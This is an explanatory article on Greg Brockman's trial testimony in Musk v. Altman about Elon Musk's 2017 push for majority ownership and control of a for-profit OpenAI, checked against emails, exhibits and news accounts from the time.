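# Greg Brockman's testimony on Elon Musk's push to control early OpenAI

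## The lawsuit, the founders and the question of control

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of betraying the charity it began as. He sued the company, its investor Microsoft, and two of his OpenAI co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge.

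Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified on 4 and 5 May. He said that in 2017 Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI too, as long as Musk owned most of it and had full control. He also described a meeting that August that left him afraid Musk would hit him. The jury later rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late (Fortune, 2026).

### The people and the charity

Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. Musk and Altman were its co-chairs, and Altman did not become chief executive until 2019. Brockman was chief technology officer, and Sutskever was a prominent researcher the group had recruited from Google.

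The fifth person who matters is Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who carried messages between him and the others. Musk was hard to reach, and Brockman testified that he and Sutskever called her "Proxy Elon", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that followed the trial day by day. The site reports that she sat on OpenAI's board from 2019 to 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which Gonzalez Rogers issued in January 2026, calls her a board member in describing events of September 2017, but she seems to have joined the board later. Zilis is also the mother of four of Musk's children, and she was a plaintiff for a while. According to an earlier order from the same court (2025), Musk's amended complaint of November 2024 added her and his AI company xAI. She had dropped out by the next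 version, in May 2025.

The four set up a nonprofit corporation, now the OpenAI Foundation (here "the nonprofit"), to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. According to the January order, the founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should build it. The nonprofit's founding certificate committed it to technology that would benefit the public, with open source release "when applicable", and ruled out private gain. Musk gave the nonprofit money and helped to run it, but he never owned any of it, because a nonprofit of this kind has no shareholders.

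Musk gave about $38 million. The January order breaks this down into payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, plus $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Accounts differ on when the quarterly payments stopped. Piedmont Exedra gives 2018, while *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) dates the whole $38 million to the period from December 2015 to May 2017. That period can't be right for the rent, but it fits the remaining $25 million or so, which equals five quarterly payments. The quarterly payments therefore more likely stopped in 2017, before or during the talks about a for-profit.

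Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding depends on the period counted. His lawyers put it at roughly 60 percent of the nonprofit's "seed funding", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout*, and counted his recruiting, introductions and business advice in addition to the money. In its request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, OpenAI (2025) reported about $133.2 million in contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020. Musk's share of that total is about 29 percent.

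### Why a charity considered becoming a business

A shortfall in donations helps to explain why the founders began to think about forming a company. OpenAI had announced at its launch that donors had committed $1 billion, but five years of giving brought in only $133.2 million. By 2017, the founders had come to believe that AGI would take hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars' worth of "compute", or computer processing power.

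A charity can earn a profit but can't pay it out to shareholders, so it can't raise money from people who would invest for a large return but wouldn't donate. It also can't offer engineers a stake in the organization. A for-profit company can do both, so over about six weeks in August and September 2017 the four founders discussed creating one. One possibility was what they called a "B-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. They also considered combining OpenAI with Tesla, Musk's car company, and selling a cryptocurrency.

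The four never formed the proposed for-profit together. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary without him in 2019. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it, more than seven times what all the donors gave in five years. The founders had been right on the narrow point that investors would pay for what donors would not.

### Owning, governing and running a company

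A founder can have several kinds of control over a company, and Musk could have had one without the others. The testimony about 2017 often does not distinguish between them.

Equity means ownership shares, which carry a claim on the company's value and usually votes. Someone with more than half of the voting shares can normally choose the directors, who make up the board. The board approves the largest decisions and hires the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. Each director has one vote, so whoever controls four seats on a board of seven controls its decisions, including whether to remove the chief executive, which a majority can do at any time.

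In a simple startup, one person can hold all of these powers, because the majority owner picks the board and the board then appoints that owner chief executive. Founders can also separate these powers by agreement, for instance by giving one founder the right to name four directors however many shares he holds.

Musk defended his terms by testifying that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but that new shareholders would dilute his position as OpenAI grew, Ortutay reported. A founder with 51 percent of a company, for example, would have 34 percent after it issued enough shares to give new investors a third of the total. Musk pointed to Tesla, where he once had a majority and now has about 15 percent.

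The comparison works for equity but less well for the board. A right to name four directors does not shrink when the company sells shares unless the agreement provides for that, and OpenAI's side said Musk had given no assurance that he would ever give up his board majority. Tesla is also an awkward example for him, since he is still its chief executive with a 15 percent stake. Still, his answer narrows the dispute a good deal, because he agreed that he had asked for most of the shares and most of the board and contested only how long that would have lasted.

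### What Musk claimed, and OpenAI's answer

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed the federal one in August. The federal case began with 26 claims, but Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them and Musk dropped others. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), two claims were left when Altman testified on 12 May, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Microsoft faced a related claim of aiding and abetting the breach.

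A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. For example, a gift to a hospital for medical research can create one, but a gift for whatever the hospital needs does not. Musk said he had given his money on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source. OpenAI replied that he had made an ordinary gift for general use. In January the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial. Unjust enrichment is a looser idea, which applies when the defendant received a benefit and has unfairly kept it at someone else's expense.

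Donors can rarely sue a charity because they dislike what it does next. Sam Brunson, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, that a dissatisfied donor's usual remedy is to stop donating. But Gonzalez Rogers had already held that the person who creates a charitable trust may enforce it, and she let Musk sue even though he had sent his money through intermediaries. Brunson also raised a harder problem for Musk, who he thought would struggle to show fraud without an explicit promise that OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary.

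OpenAI's defense focused largely on Musk's motives. Its lawyer William Savitt told the jury, "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Savitt said Musk had used his promises of funding to bully the other founders, had wanted more than half of a for-profit company, and had stopped his quarterly donations during the talks. The company also called Musk, who launched xAI in 2023, a "frustrated commercial competitor". Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the case was not about Musk, and that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity".

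A bad motive does not defeat a good legal claim, so Savitt needed to do more than make Musk look resentful. His story was also relevant to the trust. If Musk was ready in 2017 to put OpenAI's work into a company that he would mostly own, it is harder to believe that he had given his money on the strict condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. It is still possible, though, because a donor might accept a change on his own terms and object when others make a different change without him.

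### $134 billion or $150 billion

The $134 billion figure comes from Musk's January 2026 request for "disgorgement", an order to hand over wrongful gains rather than compensation for a loss. His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, put those gains at $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion for OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion for Microsoft, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The two upper figures add up to $134.49 billion.

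According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026) on 10 April, Wazzan calculated OpenAI's part by multiplying the current value of the for-profit by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. Because the company was then worth about $500 billion, $38 million in gifts led to a claim more than three thousand times as large.

Under that plan the nonprofit would have paid Musk. On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026) changed course in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, saying that he would seek nothing for his own benefit and that all the gains should go to the charity. He also asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit, make them give up their equity, hold OpenAI to its founding commitments and undo its conversion into a for-profit. OpenAI called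 this an ambush. It had a fair point about the reversal, since Wazzan had testified before trial that part of the nonprofit's economic interests "would transfer to Musk".

The amended notice gives no sum. The larger number appears in press coverage of the notice. The Decoder's *Musk updates OpenAI lawsuit to redirect potential $150B in damages*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reported "potentially more than $150 billion". BNN Bloomberg (2026) used $150 billion when the trial opened, although Fortune (2026) still used $134 billion three days earlier. Both said that the money would go to the charity, so the change of recipient does not explain the gap. A rise in OpenAI's value does not obviously explain it either. Ortutay puts that value at $852 billion at the time of the trial, and scaling Wazzan's top figure to match would give about $186 billion for OpenAI's part alone. It is safest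 to treat $134 billion as the expert's upper estimate and $150 billion as a rounder press figure of uncertain origin.

### How Brockman came to testify for the other side

In a civil trial the plaintiff presents his case first, so a defendant normally testifies in the second half, starting with questions from his own lawyer. Molo instead called Brockman as part of Musk's case, partly because of Brockman's private journal from 2017, which Musk's lawyers had obtained before the trial. A lawyer who calls an opponent may ask leading questions, which contain the answer and invite a yes or no.

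The jury therefore heard hostile questioning of Brockman first. On 4 May Molo had him agree that he had put no money into OpenAI's for-profit and that his stake in it was worth close to $30 billion, according to Local News Matters. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, then questioned him that day and the next. She went beyond the points Molo had raised and led Brockman through OpenAI's whole version of events, from the founding to the fight over control, while Musk's side was still presenting its case. Molo questioned him again at the end and returned to the $30 billion.

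Brockman's manner seemed to change depending on which lawyer was questioning him. The Verge's *OpenAI's president does 'all the things,' except answer a question* compared his manner under Molo to a high school debate club, full of quibbles over wording. Piedmont Exedra described him as "polished, focused" and keen to tell his side when Eddy questioned him. Most of his testimony about Musk's demands came during Eddy's friendlier questioning, a week after Musk had given his own account, and Brockman stood to lose his job and his equity if Musk won. His testimony may still be true, but these are good reasons to check it against documents from 2017.

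Two days before the trial, according to OpenAI's lawyers, Musk texted Brockman about a possible settlement, and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Gonzalez Rogers did not let the jury hear about the exchange. She ruled that OpenAI's lawyers should have raised it while Musk was on the stand and could not bring it in "by the backdoor" through Brockman.

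## What Brockman told the jury

Brockman's account of the fight over control starts in the summer of 2017, when a program OpenAI had trained beat a top professional at Dota 2, an online battle game. He testified that while building it, the engineers doubled the number of processors every week, and the program became twice as good each time. "There was no limit," he said, according to The Verge's live blog of the trial (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). If more computing power reliably produced better AI, OpenAI would need far more money than its donors were giving.

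Brockman told the jury that weeks before the Dota win, Musk had said a major public achievement would make it "time to create a for-profit". After the win, Musk wrote in an email, "This is the triggering event." MIT Technology Review's *Musk v. Altman week 2* (2026) reports both remarks. On this account, Musk was pushing for a for-profit company before anyone had quarreled about who would run it.

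### Musk's influence before the talks

Musk owned no part of OpenAI, but Brockman described him as someone the staff found hard to refuse. In 2017 Musk asked for help with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and four people from OpenAI, including Brockman, spent months working on it. "It was pretty clear this was not something we could say no to," he testified. *The truth Elon left out*, a rebuttal OpenAI published in January 2026, lists the other three as Sutskever, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy then took a permanent job at Tesla. When Musk told Brockman the news, he began by saying he had "an apology and a confession".

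Brockman also blamed Musk for layoffs. He said Musk had demanded a list of employees and their contributions, and OpenAI then let five to ten people go, which hurt morale and made recruiting harder. Musk's lawyer Molo later countered that Brockman had carried out the layoffs himself, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), also writing on The Verge's live blog.

Sutskever had worried about something like this from the start. In early texts to Brockman, which the jury saw, he guessed that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and worried that this would strain the whole office. He added that the others would struggle to make Musk stop because he would be "bankrolling it". The texts show that at least one founder had doubts about Musk's role long before there was a lawsuit or any equity to dispute.

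### The Teslas and the painting

Days before the August meeting, Musk gave cars to fellow OpenAI co-founders. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that each of them received a Tesla Model 3, while WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* mentions only Brockman and Sutskever. "It felt like he was buttering us up," Brockman said. He thought Musk wanted them to feel indebted. Brockman still kept the car, Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* for the television station ABC7.

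The jury also saw a text message asking Brockman whether the Tesla would make him "willing to accept massively unfavorable terms". Wang does not name the sender. If the text dates from the time of the gift, as its wording suggests, it is better evidence than Brockman's memory because it shows that someone around him already saw the car as a bargaining move.

Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026) reports a kinder explanation from Brockman, who said the cars were a thank-you for people's work. Musk had offered them in the same email thread in which he told the others that OpenAI needed to "change course", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The timing supports Brockman's suspicion but doesn't prove it, since Musk could have been grateful and also hoping the gift would make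 the next conversation easier.

That conversation took place in late August and began pleasantly. Sutskever had brought Musk a painting of a Tesla as a "token of goodwill". The founders then discussed how to divide ownership of the proposed for-profit. Brockman and Sutskever suggested that all four founders take equal shares. Brockman testified that Musk thought for several minutes, then said, "I decline."

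Musk then stood up and "stormed around the table". "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman told the jury. Instead, Musk picked up the painting. On his way out of the room, he asked Brockman and Sutskever when they would be leaving OpenAI, which confused them. In Lopatto and Field's version, he added, "I will withhold funding until you decide what you are going to do."

Zilis, Musk's adviser, called the two of them that night "to say it's not over", according to WIRED. Brockman said there were "discussions of futures that included us". The talks continued into September despite the walkout. It isn't clear whether Musk asked Zilis to call or she was trying to repair things on her own. If he asked her, storming out looks more like a tactic than a loss of temper.

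### Where the reports disagree

The journalists in the courtroom reported the same testimony differently. Most of the differences are small, but the accounts disagree about what Musk was threatening to do.

News accounts differ on small details, including the origin of the painting. Sutskever probably painted it himself, as Reuters reported. WIRED called him an amateur artist, but TechCrunch reported that he commissioned it. Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla* quotes at length from a CNBC article that said Musk tore the painting "off the wall", which is odd because he had only just received it as a gift.

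The walkout probably happened on a different day from the party at Musk's self-described "haunted mansion", and perhaps somewhere else. WIRED placed it at the mansion, a 47-acre estate in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco, where the actor Amber Heard, then Musk's girlfriend, had served the group whiskey. But NBC News's *OpenAI co-founder says he feared Musk would 'physically attack' him* placed the mansion gathering a few weeks before the walkout. Musk had warned his guests to expect "party carnage", and they found confetti and cups all over the house. MIT Technology Review also described two separate events and linked the party to the Dota win. The founders did return to the mansion later to discuss funding over more whiskey, so the walkout may still have happened there.

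Musk may also have refused an earlier proposal. Lopatto and Lawler described a first proposal for a for-profit, also in August, in which Altman suggested an equal split among the four. Musk turned it down and told the others that he could start another AI company the next day. "One tweet is all it takes," he said. This could be the same meeting, but the parting words are quite different, and Altman raised the idea rather than Brockman and Sutskever. If the meetings were separate, Brockman and Sutskever offered Musk something in late August that he had already rejected, which would make his anger easier to understand.

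The most important difference between the accounts is the condition Musk set for funding. NBC News and Lopatto and Field both quoted him as saying he would withhold funding until the others decided what to do. Reuters paraphrased this as holding back new money until they had sorted matters out. WIRED reported that he would cut off funding until Brockman and Sutskever quit, which would have been an order to leave, whereas the quoted words left them a choice. The two nearly identical quotations are better evidence than WIRED's paraphrase, which may have merged the threat with Musk's question about when they were leaving. Even so, that question strongly hinted that he expected them to leave.

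### How much weight the meeting can bear

Brockman testified under oath about something he witnessed, so his account is much more reliable than rumor. But he was also a defendant describing his accuser, nearly nine years after the event. People tend to remember the gist of a frightening scene far longer than the exact words. His testimony is therefore better evidence that Musk refused and walked out angry than that Musk said any particular sentence.

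Brockman's fear is almost impossible to check because only he knows what he felt. AFP's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reported that Musk "physically threatened" him, which goes further than the quotations support. Brockman described Musk moving quickly and angrily around a table. He did not claim that Musk raised a hand or said he would hit anyone, and there was no physical fight.

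When Molo questioned Brockman a second time, he asked whether Musk had been "being mean" to him. Molo was suggesting that Musk had bargained hard, as an experienced founder would, and that Brockman knew too little about corporate governance to recognize it. Lopatto and Field thought Brockman gave a "squishy" answer. But Molo's version is consistent with most of Brockman's account. Musk could have refused the split, walked out and stopped paying because he thought it would work, and the founders would have faced the same pressure whether or not he had really lost his temper. Lopatto and Field similarly called Musk's conduct "high-pressure negotiating tactics that failed".

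Brockman's later emails to Musk are a better reason for caution. In January 2018, five months after the meeting, he told Musk in an email that it was an "honor to work alongside him", and he confirmed on the stand that he had written it. Lopatto and Field noticed that his and Sutskever's emails to Musk regularly opened with glowing compliments. The August scene may have troubled Brockman less at the time than it did in court, or he may have been careful with a rich, easily offended man whose money OpenAI still wanted. Because he flattered Musk so regularly, his emails are a poor guide to what he privately thought of Musk, and their friendly tone does not count for much against his testimony.

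### The money for Mars and the demand for control

Brockman testified that Musk wanted more than half the equity, both because he "needed $80 billion to create a city" on Mars and because he thought his business experience had earned it. Brockman said Musk also wanted full control, which meant choosing most of the board and becoming chief executive. Altman was the only other candidate for chief executive.

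Brockman said Musk's reason for the second demand was that he disliked situations in which he lacked control. According to the CNBC article, Musk gave as examples Zip2, his first company, and SolarCity, a solar-panel business that Tesla bought in 2016. OpenAI had similarly written in January that Musk said he had been "burned" in the past by not having full control. Brockman testified that Musk would not hold that power forever, but that Musk himself would decide when to give it up.

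News coverage tended to conflate Musk's demands for a majority stake and for full control. Reuters began its story by saying that Musk wanted full control partly to help him raise $80 billion for Mars, and CNBC also linked control to Mars. Later in its story, Reuters said Musk meant to use the majority stake to fund the city. OpenAI's January account also linked the $80 billion to the equity, and gave the bad experiences as the reason for control. This reading is more sensible because Musk could sell shares to pay for rockets but couldn't sell a right to overrule the other founders.

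A 51 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth the $80 billion for Musk's Mars plan once the company was worth about $157 billion. A 25 percent stake would be worth that much once the company reached $320 billion. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 9.4 percent stake would have been enough. The Mars plan therefore gave Musk a reason to want more shares, but not much reason to want the final say over everything OpenAI did. Shares and control are not entirely separate, since someone who controls a company can protect his stake from dilution and decide when to take the company public.

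Musk's demand for equity mattered less in the end than his demand for control. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman called equity important but said the founders could not resolve the issue of control. TechCrunch reported that the others were willing to discuss giving Musk extra equity in return for a cash investment. No similar trade was possible for control, because Brockman objected to any one person having it.

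It is unclear when Musk made the Mars remark. Reuters placed it in "a particularly intense meeting" and described the August meeting immediately afterward, so a reader could easily take them for one event. Piedmont Exedra placed it in an undated discussion about equity, and Lopatto and Lawler placed it in a longer period of negotiation. NBC News, WIRED and TechCrunch do not mention Mars in their accounts of the walkout. Musk seems more likely to have made the remark in a separate conversation, but the August meeting was also about equity, so he could have made it there.

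OpenAI had published the $80 billion figure in January, almost four months before Brockman testified, so he did not invent the remark on the witness stand. According to the same post, when the founders asked what would happen after Musk, he talked about his children controlling AGI, a detail missing from the main reports of Brockman's testimony. But the post came from the company Musk was suing, and Brockman was its president. It shows that OpenAI's story was consistent over those months, but can't independently confirm what Musk said in 2017.

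Brockman could repeat Musk's words to the jury because Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets one side offer the other side's own statements against it. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. If Brockman had told the jury what a neighbor said about Musk's plans, Musk's lawyers could have objected that they had no chance to question the neighbor. That objection doesn't apply to Musk's own statements, because he was free to testify that he never made them or meant something else.

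The rule covers only an opposing party's statements, so OpenAI could use it to introduce Musk's remarks about Mars, but Musk could not use it to introduce his own more generous remarks through a friend. It also covers what an opposing party's agent says about the agent's work, which may be how the jury heard about Zilis's telephone call. The rule helped Musk too, because Brockman's journal counts as an opposing party's statement when Musk's lawyers read from it. Admitting a statement under the rule does not make it true. The jury still had to decide whether Musk had said the words attributed to him, and for the Mars remark that meant deciding whether to believe Brockman.

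### Why Brockman refused

Brockman testified that after the August meeting he struggled over whether to continue with Musk or break away. He called it "a fork in the road". The founders could accept Musk's terms, or reject them and expect him to leave and build a rival. Brockman said "the one thing we could not accept" was to give Musk "unilateral, absolute control, potentially, over the AGI".

Brockman's main objection to Musk having control was that nobody should have that much power over AGI. He reminded the jury that Musk had said Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, should not become the "Dictator of AGI". Brockman agreed, and thought the same should apply to Musk.

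This is a strong argument against Musk in particular, because keeping AGI out of one company's hands was a large part of why he helped found OpenAI. Brockman's complaint was that Musk wanted to decide for himself when his control would end. Musk could have answered that his control would be temporary and Google's might not be, or that four equal owners could deadlock while DeepMind pulled ahead. Those are real concerns, but they support giving someone a tie-breaking vote or a fixed term in charge, rather than letting Musk choose when to give up control.

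Brockman's other reason was that Musk did not understand AI. "He knows rockets, he knows electric cars," he said, but Musk "did not — and does not — know AI". He added that he did not expect Musk to spend enough time on the subject to become good at it.

His example was Alec Radford, a researcher who had shown Musk an early chatbot. Brockman testified that Musk disliked its replies, kept calling the system stupid, and said kids on the internet could do better. This left Radford "absolutely crushed", and he almost gave up AI research. Brockman and Sutskever spent a lot of time rebuilding his confidence. The work Radford had shown Musk later became the basis for ChatGPT. In Brockman's view, Musk had failed to see its potential. "You needed to dream a little bit," he said.

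Musk may have been right that the chatbot was bad. Brockman's complaint was that Musk missed what it could become, but few people saw that in 2017, and the anecdote would carry little weight if ChatGPT had flopped. None of the main accounts gives a date for the demonstration. NBC News called the system GPT-1, which OpenAI did not release until June 2018, four months after Musk had left the board, so Radford must have shown him an unfinished version or something earlier. If the demonstration came after September 2017, it can't have influenced the decision to refuse Musk's terms, although it could still have confirmed Brockman's opinion of him.

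Brockman's objection to anyone having absolute control of AGI would rule out an expert as well as Musk, while his objection to Musk's ignorance might have allowed a better-informed founder to hold the same powers. He said absolute control was the thing he could not accept. This explains why he would refuse Musk control while still considering Altman for chief executive, since a chief executive whom the board can dismiss has much less power than Musk was asking for.

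Outside the courthouse, Marc Toberoff, who represented Musk alongside Molo, offered reporters another explanation. He said the real issue was why Brockman wanted to share control, and pointed to his desire for wealth. Brockman did have money at stake. An equal split would have given him 25 percent of the company, compared with a little over 16 percent if Musk had taken 51 percent and the other three had divided the rest equally. Brockman told the jury that the mission had always been his "primary motivation", but his journal from that autumn makes that somewhat harder to believe. A desire for more shares would explain why he turned down Musk's division of the equity, but it is less obvious why a man interested only in money would break with his richest backer over who controlled the board.

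### Musk's conditions and his exit

The talks about a for-profit collapsed in September. Brockman testified that Musk then told the other three to either leave and start their own company or carry on with the nonprofit as it was. They said they would carry on with the nonprofit.

Musk still did not resume his quarterly donations. He first wanted the right to fill two more seats on the nonprofit's board. He also wanted the founders to promise to stay for two years and not to recruit OpenAI's employees after leaving. According to OpenAI's January post, Zilis brought these terms to Brockman and Sutskever in early October, while Piedmont Exedra reported that the terms also applied to Altman.

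Some of these terms had an ordinary purpose, since a donor whose key researchers have just discussed leaving might well ask them to stay before he donates again. But together the terms would have left the founders with very little bargaining power. They could not have left for two years, and after that they could not have taken their colleagues with them. Musk would have remained free to start a competitor at Tesla at any time, which OpenAI later gave as one of its reasons for hesitating. The two board seats would have given Musk more power over the nonprofit just after he had failed to get control of a company, and they had little to do with keeping researchers.

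Brockman said the founders never agreed. They stayed at OpenAI, and the quarterly payments never restarted. Lopatto and Lawler reported that Musk had stopped the payments during the negotiations, which also suggests the last one was made in 2017.

The ultimatum matters because Musk accused the others of deceiving him about the nonprofit, though Lopatto and Field wrote that they could not see its importance, since both sides kept negotiating afterwards. The founders had told Musk they would continue with the nonprofit, and he could take that as a promise. But Brockman testified that he never gave the firm commitment Musk wanted, and Musk withheld his money for lack of one. If that is right, Musk knew by the end of 2017 that the others had not bound themselves to the nonprofit. That would not show what he believed when he made his earlier gifts, which were most of what he gave.

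Musk next proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman said the offer came with a budget of $1 billion a year and that the work would have to be secret. He recalled that Musk, describing his own plans for AGI at Tesla, explained the secrecy by saying "the shareholders wouldn't like it." That remark is awkward for Musk if he gave his money on the condition that OpenAI share its technology openly. Brockman also told the jury that open source was "not a topic of conversation" while Musk was there, which is hard to reconcile with a founding certificate that mentions it.

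The other founders did not want to join Tesla, and they discussed voting Musk off the nonprofit's board. Brockman and Sutskever decided against it because it felt wrong. Musk wrote in an email on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board in February.

According to Brockman, Musk said goodbye in a speech to the staff, telling them that he saw no path for OpenAI and would work on AGI at Tesla. When employees asked questions, Musk said he would not work on safety there and would just try to catch up with DeepMind, and the staff reacted badly. Many people must have heard this speech, so it would have been riskier to invent than a remark in a private meeting. If Brockman reported it accurately, it is in tension with Musk's testimony that he was suing to save a mission of developing AI safely. Musk might reply that he held a charity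 to a higher standard than his own car company.

Brockman called Musk's departure the "end of an era" and said he mainly felt "relief". Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, also asked whether Brockman had ever promised Musk that OpenAI would not create a for-profit subsidiary. He said he had not. According to CNBC, he also said he had never heard anyone else make Musk a commitment about the company's structure.

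## What the emails and company records of 2017 show

Brockman testified nearly nine years after the talks, but he, Musk, Sutskever and Zilis wrote to each other throughout them. Their messages, including some of Musk's own, support much of what Brockman said about control. They contain little evidence for or against what he said about Mars.

Many of the messages became exhibits, the numbered documents a court admits as evidence. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes those released by 1 May, three days before Brockman took the stand. *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, gives the full text of many emails, which its compiler transcribed with AI and checked. OpenAI (2024) had already published some of the emails in a December blog post, during Musk's lawsuit. Each side picked documents that suited it, so a conversation missing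 from the record may still have happened.

### Who wanted a company

On 13 July 2017 Brockman texted Zilis about a meeting with Musk, where discussion of a merger with Cerebras, a chip startup, had turned to OpenAI's structure. Musk had said that a nonprofit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed.

Eight days later Musk sent them an article about China's plans for AI and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit working on research and hardware in 2018, and at some point turn into a government project. Musk sent his "triggering event" email on 11 August, the night of the Dota win.

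Musk had doubted the nonprofit for longer than that. In November 2015, before OpenAI existed, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that choosing a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". So Brockman was right that Musk wanted a for-profit before anyone quarreled over who would run it. But Brockman also wanted one, and he was the one who proposed a date for it.

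Musk also offered the Teslas in that July thread, about five weeks before the late August meeting. The timing makes the offer look less like a bribe for that meeting, although the cars may have arrived much closer to it.

In August, Zilis wrote to Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, about setting up the for-profit: "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely." She did not yet know who would lead the company, but she wrote that Brockman "100% doesn't want to run it". This is some of the best evidence for Brockman's account, because two people who worked for Musk were talking privately and neither had any reason to make him look domineering.

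### The donation Musk held back

By 20 August, Musk's $5 million donation for the third quarter was on hold. *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) reports that Zilis wrote that day that OpenAI would probably notice within the week, and that the news could have a "big psychological impact" on the founders. Later in August, Birchall told Musk that he had held off on the usual payment and asked whether to continue. Musk said yes (Exhibit 662). Musk did not tell Brockman and Sutskever until 1 September.

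The records show that Musk's quarterly payments stopped in 2017. Chris Clark of OpenAI sent Musk letters acknowledging $5 million in March and another $5 million in June, and Birchall then withheld the next payment. The local news report that put the cut-off in 2018 was probably wrong or referring to Musk's departure from the board. Musk continued to support OpenAI in smaller ways. He kept paying its rent, and in January 2018 Clark thanked him for four Teslas worth about $250,000 in total.

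The dates also complicate Brockman's account of the walkout. He recalled that Musk, as he left, threatened to withhold funding, but Musk was already withholding it by late August. At first, Musk may simply have been reluctant to keep paying for a nonprofit he expected to replace, since the freeze couldn't pressure the founders until they knew about it. Telling them gave him leverage, whatever his original reason.

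### Seven questions for Musk

Brockman and Sutskever discussed their worries with Zilis over the weekend of 26 and 27 August. At 12:01 a.m. on Monday, she sent Musk a list of seven unanswered questions (Exhibit 152), adding that she was only passing on what she had heard.

The first two questions were about control. The founders asked whether Musk needed absolute control at the start, or whether they could overrule him if "literally everyone else disagreed". They were firmer about the longer term. Zilis said "*the* non-negotiable" was an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Power over the company had to be shared after the first two or three years, whatever happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

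The founders also wanted to know how much time Musk would spend on the company. They could accept him having more control if he spent more time on it, or less control if he spent less time, but not more control with less time. Brockman still leaned toward an equal split of equity, and Zilis told Musk she disagreed with that. The founders thought the pool of employee shares Musk proposed was too small, and they wanted to raise much more than $100 million because a data center alone could cost that much.

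Zilis ended with terms she thought would satisfy Brockman and Sutskever. Musk could have nearly full control if he worked five to ten hours a week, with an override for extreme situations and a guaranteed end to his control after two or three years. If she understood them correctly, they were willing to let Musk run almost everything for a while but objected to control with no fixed end.

Musk replied seven minutes later. He called the list "very annoying", asked Zilis to encourage them to "go start a company", and added, "I've had enough."

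Musk kept negotiating for another three weeks after saying he had had enough. None of the documents in The Verge's list describes the walkout, so it is hard to tell whether Zilis wrote just before or just after it. But Brockman's preference that weekend for an equal split matches the offer he said Musk refused.

### Fifty-one percent

On 4 September Brockman and Zilis exchanged messages about Musk's latest proposal. One of them wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent. OpenAI attributes this message to Zilis, while *OpenAI email archives* attributes it to Brockman. OpenAI is probably right, because the same person had earlier mentioned "your overrule provision", and the idea of overruling Musk had come from Brockman and Sutskever. If Zilis wrote the message, Musk's own adviser recorded his demand for a majority at the time.

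That month Birchall also sent Musk a tidier copy of a cap table, a list of who would own what percentage of the company. Birchall described it as the one that "Ilya and Greg are proposing" (Exhibit 153). It gave Musk 51.20 percent, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each. The four founders would together have owned 84.23 percent, and the remaining 15.77 percent was apparently for employees.

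By September, Brockman was offering Musk a majority of the shares and proposing to take 11 percent himself, less than half of what an equal split would have given him. He had already given way on the shares when he objected to Musk's control. This makes it harder to believe that he turned Musk down because he wanted more shares, as Musk's lawyer Toberoff suggested outside the courthouse.

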